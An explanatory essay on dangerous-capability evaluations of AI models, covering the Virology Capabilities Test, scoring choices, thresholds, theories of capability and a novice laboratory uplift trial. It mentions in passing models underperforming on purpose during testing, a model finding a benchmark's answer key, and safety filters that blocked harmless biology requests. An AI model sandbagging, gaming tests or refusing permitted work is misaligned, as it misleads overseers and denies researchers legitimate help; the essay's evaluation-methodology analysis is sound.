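# How dangerous-capability evaluations decide what counts as a capability

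## How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. Most of these tests concern chemical and biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, or AI that carries out AI research on its own. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests before a release, sometimes with outside specialists, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Safeguards stop people from using a model's abilities for harm, and they include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and limiting who gets access.

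Developers have to test a model for dangerous capabilities because they do not build its abilities in one at a time. The model picks up knowledge of virology or hacking during training, and developers find out afterwards how far that knowledge goes. *Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting a model's abilities "a fun guessing game". It cites two early papers on this kind of testing, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Toby Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong and colleagues, 2024).

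In the same two years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's public policy on what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. It centers on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or other duties when a model reaches them. In a recent example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

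Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure in four steps. Testers work out how a model could cause harm, design substitute tasks, try to get the model to do them and, if it succeeds, withhold the model or resolve the risk before release. This outline omits many of the choices that determine the result, such as how to score an answer, whom to compare the model with, where to set the cutoff and how to word the conclusion. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) illustrates all of these choices. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, released it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, and developers still use it.

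### From a threat to a set of questions

Testing starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Anthropic, which ran the VCT on its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in 2026, has one threat model about people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon and use it. If nobody imagines a danger at this stage, the evaluation won't test for it, however careful the later work is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has also trained on genomic data. It might spot biological dangers that people miss, and nobody would have written a task for them.

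The threat model also affects which kind of test to run. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the options. The cheapest is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. Testers can also check whether the model supplies a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, meaning a point where most would-be attackers get stuck. Or they can simulate a long stretch of the attack with volunteers, only some of whom can use the model. This measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it, but it takes far more time and money than a set of questions.

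The VCT is closest to a bottleneck test. Its construct, the thing its makers want to measure but cannot observe directly, is the ability to help with practical virology, especially troubleshooting. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that researchers learn much of this skill in lab meetings and hallway conversations, and that it isn't in textbooks. This construct leaves out hands-on lab work and most of the steps toward a weapon, including obtaining a pathogen, producing it in quantity and releasing it.

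Nobody can test the construct by having a model help make a weapon, so testers use a proxy task, a safer or cheaper task in place of the harmful one. Here the proxy is a set of exam questions. SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them through the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, with at least a year of graduate-level research behind them; the average was just under six. They wrote up problems from their own laboratory work. A typical question sets out an experiment, often with an image, and the task is to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio threw out any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. By its count 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, of which 322 survived, 221 of them with an image. (In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating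 Expert-Level Virology Skills* the number of virologists is 57; the two figures may count different groups.)

SecureBio left general molecular and cell biology out of the VCT, along with a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous to include. The test therefore omits some of the most worrying material, even though concern about such material is why the test matters. SecureBio acknowledges that the VCT covers only standard methods that laboratories use daily for good purposes, and that the score does not measure hazard.

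The validity of such a score is how well it supports the conclusions people draw from it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a poor result on a proxy is evidence of safety only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. Otherwise, a model that fails the questions might still help an attacker by another route. A proxy can also overstate what a model can do. Anthropic has used a different SecureBio test, in which a model designs DNA fragments meant to slip past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Anthropic found that the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. The company plans to drop the test.

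### Getting answers and counting them

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to get its best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This effort is called elicitation. Refusals are the first obstacle in biology, so Anthropic ran several of its tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the usual training to decline harmful requests. Even this snapshot sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks.

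Smaller settings also affect scores. In 2026 Anthropic updated its copy of the VCT so that newer models could use their settings for extended thinking and effort. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which put Mythos 5 ahead. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, which seems right, and a lead of three or four points is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

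Evaluators also have to decide how to score partly correct answers and refusals. Many of SecureBio's questions have several correct options, and a test taker has to select all of them, so someone who understands most of a problem can get the same mark as someone who understands none of it. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4, still had a higher score on a related test about dangerous human pathogens. Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions and did very well on the rest. SecureBio leaves refusals out of these "refusal-corrected" scores; if it had counted them as zeros, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%. Both methods are defensible, but leaving refusals out gives an idea of what a model knows, while counting them as zeros comes closer to what an ordinary user would get from it.

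When answers are long, graders use a rubric, a list of points that earn credit. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 two extended virology tasks and set 0.80 as the threshold for a notable result. The model scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, lower than its predecessors' scores. Anthropic read the answers, found that they were shorter and skipped small steps that earn credit, and concluded that the model had not become less capable. That is a sensible reading, but it means Anthropic did not rely on the score alone.

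### The comparison and the cutoff

Testers need a baseline, the performance of people or earlier models, to judge whether a score of 44% on a hard test is high. SecureBio gave expert virologists questions from its test that matched their declared specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test came out, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered.

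Oddly, specialists answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly in their own fields. The strict marking may explain some of this. SecureBio's explanation is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts matched this consensus less often than it had expected, while models, trained on text from across the field, match it well. Part of the gap between experts and models may therefore reflect how well each predicts the agreed answer. SecureBio also found a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the key, and asked how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

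The baseline also leaves out help from colleagues. Virologists ask each other about failed experiments, as SecureBio's account describes from first-hand experience during a PhD, so a lone expert is weaker than a working laboratory. The threat model also concerns people with basic training, whereas the comparison is with specialists, and a model that beats a specialist at answering questions does not necessarily make a beginner competent. One objection to the VCT is that only someone with real expertise could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where the difficult questions arise. Settling that would require experiments with beginners.

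Scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the highest so far, for an OpenAI model tested in several configurations.

| Test taker | VCT score | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
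| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | about 61% | SecureBio |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the VCT, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on a revised version that leaves less room for shortcuts, which is evidence against the suspicion that models do well by exploiting flaws in the questions. Models still fall short of a perfect score. Most public question sets on biological risk quickly stopped being useful because models came close to a perfect score, but Epoch AI, a research group, singled out the VCT as an exception among the tests it examined.

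Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it reaches the expert average of 0.221. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, before the test was public. A cutoff at that level cannot distinguish between today's leading models.

Scores also don't convert directly into capability thresholds, because frameworks describe thresholds in words. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and no percentage on the VCT corresponds to "significantly". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's later decision that a newer model had not reached its second, higher biological threshold, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what number would have led to the opposite decision.

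So someone has to weigh the evidence and write a conclusion. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had the VCT score, two results above 0.80 on the extended virology tasks, a poor result on the DNA test and the opinions of experts who had tried the model. It wrote that the results suggest the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons, and that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model does. It then applied the protections that go with crossing the threshold, including real-time filters and security against theft of the model. A reader told only that Anthropic treats the model as having the capability would not learn of this uncertainty.

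### What success and failure can show

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. Completing a task shows that the model can do at least that much. If it fails, the testers know only that it did not succeed with their prompts and tools, and they have no principled way to know whether better ones would have changed the outcome.

A low score may reflect a model's scaffolding, meaning the tools and software around it, rather than the limit of what the model can do. A benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 tested, among other things, whether models could exploit buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. When a project called Naptime gave it different scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it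 could try repeatedly.

This matters most when a poor or middling result is used to conclude that a model is below a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum holds that a bottleneck test can establish that risk is low enough by showing that the bottleneck would remain even if the model were widely available. Barnett and Thiergart accept something like this for misuse by people, but only in principle. Testers need to find only what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could do, and they have the advantage of being able to use versions without refusal training and to train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer gives it away, and a state with money and specialists may be better at elicitation than they are. The problem is harder still with a model that might act against its developers' wishes, because it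 could underperform on purpose.

They propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind a safety claim and justify them to outside experts, and halting development if the justification falls short. This rule is severe because they think many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present.

Barnett and Thiergart also point out that the lower bound holds only for the kind of tasks in the test. A model that answers 60% of one set of questions will probably do about as well on more questions of the same kind, but real situations differ from test questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% therefore shows that it can answer a majority of VCT questions, but the score could overstate or understate its ability to get a beginner through months of laboratory work.

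### False alarms and missed dangers

Testers can mistakenly conclude that a model has a dangerous ability (a false alarm) or that it lacks one (a missed danger).

A false alarm harms legitimate users, such as biology researchers, and the developer that loses their business. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked requests about advanced biological research and passed them to another model. Vetted scientists could apply for access to the same abilities through Mythos 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% two months later because the filters were catching too many harmless requests. It continued to block virology and toxicology requests. The filters misjudged single requests, whereas an evaluation judges a whole model, but a mistaken evaluation would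 put the same filters in front of the same researchers.

A missed danger would mostly harm members of the public, who had no part in choosing the test or the cutoff. The developer that chose them would save the expense of safeguards and keep its customers. That gives a developer a reason to prefer missed dangers to false alarms, though Anthropic leaned toward risking a false alarm with Mythos 5.1. Doing so was fairly inexpensive because Anthropic already had the protections in place from earlier models. It acknowledges that when this is the case, it may spend less time on whether a model has really crossed a threshold. A developer would have to spend much more if a finding called for safeguards nobody had built yet.

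## What it means to say that a model can do something

Suppose a model produces a working attack on a computer system in one attempt out of twenty. One tester might report that the model can do it because it has succeeded once, while another might report that it can't because it nearly always fails. They agree on the results but mean different things by "can", and safeguards and release decisions may depend on whose conclusion is used. Philosophers, measurement specialists and scholars of technology have each proposed ways to understand such claims, which lead to different tests.

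### Success when the model tries

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's 2024 definition, under which a machine-learning system is capable of a task when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The definition adapts an old analysis of human ability, in which being able to swim means that you would swim if you tried.

The "if" deals with success for the wrong reason. Without it, testers could say that a model can do whatever it does reliably with some choice of prompt, settings and tools. That definition allows for bad luck and bad prompts, but it also counts memorised answers as ability. A man who has memorised which vases in a collection are Ming and which are forgeries will sort that collection perfectly, yet he may be helpless with a new vase. Models also memorise answers. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect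 questions, so a high score on them was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

A model tries to do a task, in this sense, when that is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the model wants anything. Testers can check this by changing parts of the task. The output should change when they alter something that matters to the task and stay the same when they alter something that doesn't. For example, if a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question should not. A model instructed to always print 57 would also get the first sum right, but it would print 57 for 24 + 34 too, because it is repeating a number rather than adding.

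To run this kind of evaluation, testers pick a range of tasks and several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test of whether the model was trying, and count how often the rest succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability, though the evidence is weaker when fewer outputs remain.

This explains some practices in dangerous-capability testing. Refusal training mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task, and probably has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. That is a reason to test "helpful-only" snapshots, as Anthropic does, and to leave refusals out of the score, as SecureBio does. Claude Opus 4's high refusal-corrected score still calls for caution, because the many questions it declined may have been harder than the few it answered. Similarly, a filter that blocked every harmful answer would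 prevent the product from helping an attacker, but the model inside would keep the ability, and so would a stolen copy.

The definition also affects comparisons between models. A prompt that suits one model can make another perform below its ability, so giving every model the same prompt can be unfair. On the conditional account, testers should give each model the conditions under which it does best. Testers could abuse this rule by putting the answer in the prompt, but the requirement to try rules that out, because a model that copies out an answer is not attempting the task.

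This account is harder to apply to dangerous tasks. Everyone knows which changes to an addition question matter, but almost any change to a long virology protocol might matter, so the test for trying may give no clear result. A model that fails on purpose isn't trying, so its failures shouldn't count, but testers may not be able to tell deliberate failures from genuine ones. The account also faces the lower-bound problem that Barnett and Thiergart describe, because testers would have to search every set of conditions to show that a capability is absent.

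The account also leaves out the people who use the model. A beginner might write malware with a model's help even if the model could not write it alone. Uplift depends on what the two achieve together, so a definition of what the model can do is not enough to determine it.

### A score as evidence

A simpler definition leaves out hidden ability. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol" and calls it "clearly observable and measurable via benchmarks". This keeps testers' claims close to what they tested. But it also means that GPT-4 Turbo had one capability with its original tools and another with Naptime's, and a regulator could learn little from either result about what the model could do with a third set of tools.

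Psychologists who design tests for people usually treat a score as evidence of something they cannot observe. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies this idea to AI, treating a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts a system's success, given how hard each task is. This approach then requires an explanation of how the property produces the system's answers.

There are several ways to do so, as Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out. Nearly all AI benchmarks rely, without mentioning it, on classical test theory:

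observed score = true score + random error

Over many questions the errors cancel, so the average is the ability, and every question counts equally. Item response theory, which underlies many standardised exams, gives each question its own properties. In a simple version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Two models with the same number of correct answers can come out with different abilities, depending on which questions they missed. Other theories divide ability into skills and specify which questions need which skills.

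All of these theories come from testing people and assume that mistakes are random, but a model's mistakes often depend on the wording of the question. Jo and Wilson measured this effect on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with seven billion parameters. The models did eight tasks, such as picking the longer of two words, spotting sarcasm and judging whether an argument is valid, with the questions in their original wording and in 20 variants each.

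A model's score on the original wording differed from its average across the variants by up to 15 percentage points, and was higher for some models and tasks and lower for others. On individual questions, the result for one wording differed from the result across all wordings by an average of 10 to 50 points. Rankings also changed. On questions about causation, a Gemma model with one billion parameters beat the four-billion version on the original wording but lost to it across the variants.

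Jo and Wilson then analysed the results under four theories. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way, but one Qwen model had the same accuracy on sarcasm as on sorting words into categories and a lower ability score on sarcasm, because the sarcasm questions were easier. The two skill-based theories gave different results for social reasoning. One attributed poor film recommendations entirely to poor social reasoning. The other also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, and gave the same models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

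These are weak models by current standards, and stronger ones seem steadier. In what Jo and Wilson call an initial probe, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version shifted by roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. The disagreement over social reasoning is harder to dismiss as a weakness of small models. Even if a model gave the same answer to every wording, an evaluator would still need a theory to draw conclusions about social reasoning from its answers.

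Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish a card that states what a higher score should mean, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether another plausible theory gives the same result. One objection is that averages give developers the quick, comparable numbers they need. Jo and Wilson accept averages for that purpose, but an average still depends on its assumptions when someone later quotes it as proof of progress or safety.

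### From the score to the claim

Benchmarks began as a move away from grand claims about AI. In the late 1980s, after years of disappointing promises about general intelligence, the US defence research agency DARPA started judging AI research on narrow tasks, using data the systems had not seen. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts how attention moved from accuracy on a task to "capabilities" once models became general-purpose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) points out the irony that researchers now use benchmark scores to support claims about general ability.

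One approach to justifying claims about what a model can do adapts validity theory from educational testing. Researchers state exactly what they want to conclude from a test score, list the conditions under which that conclusion would follow, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet results therefore support claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how often a model will be right on other pictures. A developer deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold needs to know more than how models rank.

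The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It's reasonable to infer from this that the model can answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but the result is weak evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning.

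Capabilities are constructs, so claims about them need more than good sampling. Freiesleben and Zezulka call for a theory of what the construct is and how it connects to related constructs, and for test items that represent what the theory links to it. A test can fail by leaving out part of the construct, as the Virology Capabilities Test would if anyone used it to measure the ability to help make a weapon. A test can also measure something irrelevant. Models may do well on the virology test partly because they are good at predicting what virologists agree on. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a cruder case where a model recognises a benchmark and finds the answer key. The model's score then mixes skill at web research with skill at exploiting the test. On the conditional account, the model was trying to find the key, not do the research.

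Some reviewers already apply these standards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies partly on whether they tested other explanations for their results, such as memorisation or plain compliance with instructions. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues recommend that evaluators define a loose concept precisely before they design a way to measure it. The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is an obvious candidate for such a definition.

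Freiesleben and Zezulka treat deciding what to do about a score, even one that has been interpreted soundly, as a further inference with its own conditions: the decision rule should reflect the value of acting for the intended goal, be fair across groups, and avoid harmful effects on the wider system. A developer that turns on filters when a score passes a cutoff therefore has to defend the cutoff as well as the score. Anthropic's filters blocked harmless requests from biologists, who had a stake in the decision to use filters even if the evaluation was accurate.

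### Who does the testing

Gabriel Grill, a researcher at the University of Michigan, is concerned with who tests models and what they gain from it. In *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), he draws on science and technology studies, a field that includes ethnographic work on how people measure things, and describes capabilities as "contested constructions". Public beliefs about what a model can do come from benchmark scores, demonstrations, news reports and social media, and companies with money at stake influence all of these.

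When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported a score of 90% for a capability it chose to label "general", against 86.4% for ChatGPT. The scores came from multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Such presentations can greatly affect a company's value. An error by Google's Bard chatbot during a product showcase took about $100 billion off the company's value in a day.

Grill also calls capabilities "situated accomplishments", meaning that people and machines achieve them together in a particular setting. One person used ChatGPT to identify an illness that doctors had been unable to diagnose. That success depended partly on what the user typed, and partly on the work of the people who wrote the training text and those who rated the model's answers. Someone with other symptoms and another prompt might get nonsense, so this case doesn't show that ChatGPT can diagnose illness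 in general.

Grill worries most about conflicts of interest. The few companies that can afford to build the largest models also decide which outsiders get access, and they profit when the results impress people. Many academics who write tests depend on good relations with the same companies. When Microsoft researchers described one of OpenAI's models as an early version of artificial general intelligence, critics lacked the data to check the claim, and readers had to decide whom to trust. Grill thinks more testing under these arrangements would mostly produce more conflicting results. He asks for public support for independent testers who can also question what performance is "good enough", and for whom.

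Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. They propose three levels of access, from seeing only inputs and outputs to examining the model's internals with comprehensive information, so that evaluators and policymakers can describe what an outside test involved.

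Grill writes mainly about companies that exaggerate, but developers have mixed incentives about dangerous capabilities. A finding of danger may require expensive safeguards, but it also advertises a powerful model. Grill also distrusts safety testing because he thinks a focus on risks to humanity's survival can shield companies from criticism over present harms. That argument is about priorities and doesn't show that any particular test result is wrong.

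A more direct reply to Grill is that some abilities have effects that don't depend on what anyone calls them. If a model writes code that breaks into a server, the break-in has happened however people describe it, and claiming that a faulty exploit works does not make it work. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to accept this and still hold that test results need interpretation. Some philosophers hold that a test is valid when the attribute it measures causes the score, and others that validity depends on the argument people can give for their reading of the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider these views compatible. On their account, an ability can exist and produce results while people still have to argue about what to conclude from them.

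That seems right, and it narrows Grill's claim. A break-in is hard to contest, but a label such as "advanced hacking capability" is easier to dispute because someone chose which break-ins to count, against what defences and with how much human help. Grill also suggests renaming "accuracy" as "test agreement", because it records how closely a model's answers match those that particular people selected. His term describes a score on the Virology Capabilities Test more accurately.

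### One success in twenty

Take again the model whose attacks work 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 of them all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

or 92%. Fourteen attempts already give better than even odds.

On the conditional account, a model that succeeds 5% of the time cannot do the task in a single attempt, because 5% is not reliable success. But testers may choose the conditions, and a program that runs the model 50 times and keeps whatever works counts as another tool. With that tool, the model succeeds fairly reliably, so it can do the task, provided the program only checks answers and doesn't supply them. The standard of reliability can also vary with the harm, since for some abilities even one success is too many.

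On the measurement account, 5% estimates the chance of success in one attempt, and 92% estimates the chance of success within 50. Which of these "can" should refer to depends on the claim being made. The effect of retrying also depends on how success is spread across tasks, which the 5% average doesn't show. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 50 attempts at each raise the score to about 92%. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, the score stays at 5%. If it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and none on the others, the score rises to about 50%.

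Grill attributes the success to the attacker, the checking program and the model together. The developer usually chooses which figure to publish, and publishing 5% gives a very different impression from publishing 92%.

The practical questions for an attacker are whether they can recognise a success and what they lose with each failure. The figures below are all for the same model, with a 5% chance of success per attempt.

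| What the attacker does | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Tries once | 5% |
| Tries 50 times and can see which attempt worked | 92% |
| Generates 50 answers, can't tell which is right, and uses one | 5% |
| Keeps trying, with a 10% risk of getting caught after each failure | 34% |

Checking matters even more when an attack has several steps. If each of four steps has a 5% chance of success and the attacker can't check any of them before the end, about one run in 160,000 succeeds. An attacker who can check each step, and try it up to 50 times, completes all four about 73% of the time.

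If testers run this model ten times, they have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that it cannot do the task. Because attackers can try repeatedly, testers need to make enough attempts to detect a low success rate before ruling out an ability. They also need to publish how many attempts they made.

Software often suits repeated attempts, because an exploit either gives control of a machine or doesn't, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of the target program. A laboratory experiment can take weeks to fail, use up scarce materials and leave a beginner with no idea which step went wrong, so a 5% success rate is much less useful to an attacker there. A model that is good at troubleshooting could narrow that difference by helping the beginner work out what to change before the next attempt.

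## A laboratory trial with 153 novices, and its recount

In the summer of 2025, Active Site tested whether language models would help 153 beginners with work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, is a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it was unclear whether it could help someone with little laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies, including Anthropic's, had been small or short.

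*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was open only to people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five recruits were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so many knew some biology despite having little lab experience. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned them to two groups. The 77 people in the model group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The 76 in the internet group had search engines, videos, journals and read-only access to forums, and Active Site blocked AI tools on their devices and network.

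Participants attempted five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks model part of virus recovery, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. The other two were a warm-up in pipetting and a later task in measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick materials from an inventory that also listed things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked.

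Access to the models was random, so a difference between the arms that is too large to be luck can be attributed to the models. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which arm they came from. But the trial leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials. It also kept the tasks separate, so someone who failed to assemble the DNA could still try to produce the virus with DNA that Active Site provided. Hong and colleagues warn that success in the trial wouldn't show that a participant could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

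### The result

Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more flattering one afterwards. The measure was the share of participants in each arm who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model arm and five in the internet arm completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks.

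| Task | Model arm | Internet arm | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

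The intervals give the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. On the core tasks, the models could have done anything from cutting success to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, about 19% in the internet arm and 40% in the model arm. At the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is poor evidence that models make no difference.

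The trial is better evidence against a large difference, at least in percentage points. The interval runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes the 22-point gain the trial was designed to detect. When hardly anyone succeeds, even a ratio of 2.6 means only a few more successes per hundred people. Whether that matters depends on the threat model, and it could matter a great deal if thousands of people might try.

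Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a single statistical analysis. It estimates that access to language models multiplied success on the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio was 0.79. Pooling changed the estimate from a small harm to a small benefit because it also uses results from the other tasks, and the model arm did better on most of them. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which is a reason to give it less weight than the registered comparison, though it uses more of the data.

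Other secondary results also lean towards a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people in the model arm than in the internet arm completed each step except the last one in cloning. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the model arm and 63% of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference among all participants narrowly missed significance. I would be cautious about the result for frequent attendees, because access to a model may have affected who kept coming. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the extra chances of a lucky result.

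After the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who belonged to which arm, Active Site also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. It had given participants only small amounts of DNA, and it set the new cutoff to match what its own staff could achieve. The timing makes favouritism towards either arm unlikely, but the success rates for virus production, and for the core tasks as a whole, would have been the same or lower under the original cutoff.

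The result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was a 12% success rate with the internet alone and 27% with models. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

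### One coding rule

Cloning was the only task on which the model arm finished behind. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of what had gone wrong. It begins with a step that requires no manual skill. Active Site had given participants the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA, and they had to work out which ones would fit together into the two products it wanted. They could do this entirely at a computer, so a good model should have helped.

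Of the 77 people in the model arm, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues originally coded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to make both products. This suggests that most participants knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

However, the code recorded what people had requested. Many had asked for several pieces of DNA, and the original coding counted a request as right if it included the correct pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong assembly method. That left 29 who could have succeeded.

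| People in the model arm | Original coding | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not coded | 29 |
| Made both products | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on stage | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

Under either rule, 48 of the 60 people failed. The original coding places 44 of those failures after the choice of materials, where a lack of manual skill is the obvious explanation. The recount of the same laboratory work places only 17 there and attributes the other 31, most of the failures, to a plan that could not have worked.

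In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) recommends asking of any AI evaluation what it measured and what claims that supports. Asking this would have revealed the problem. The original code measured whether the right items appeared on an order form, which is weak evidence that participants knew which ones to use.

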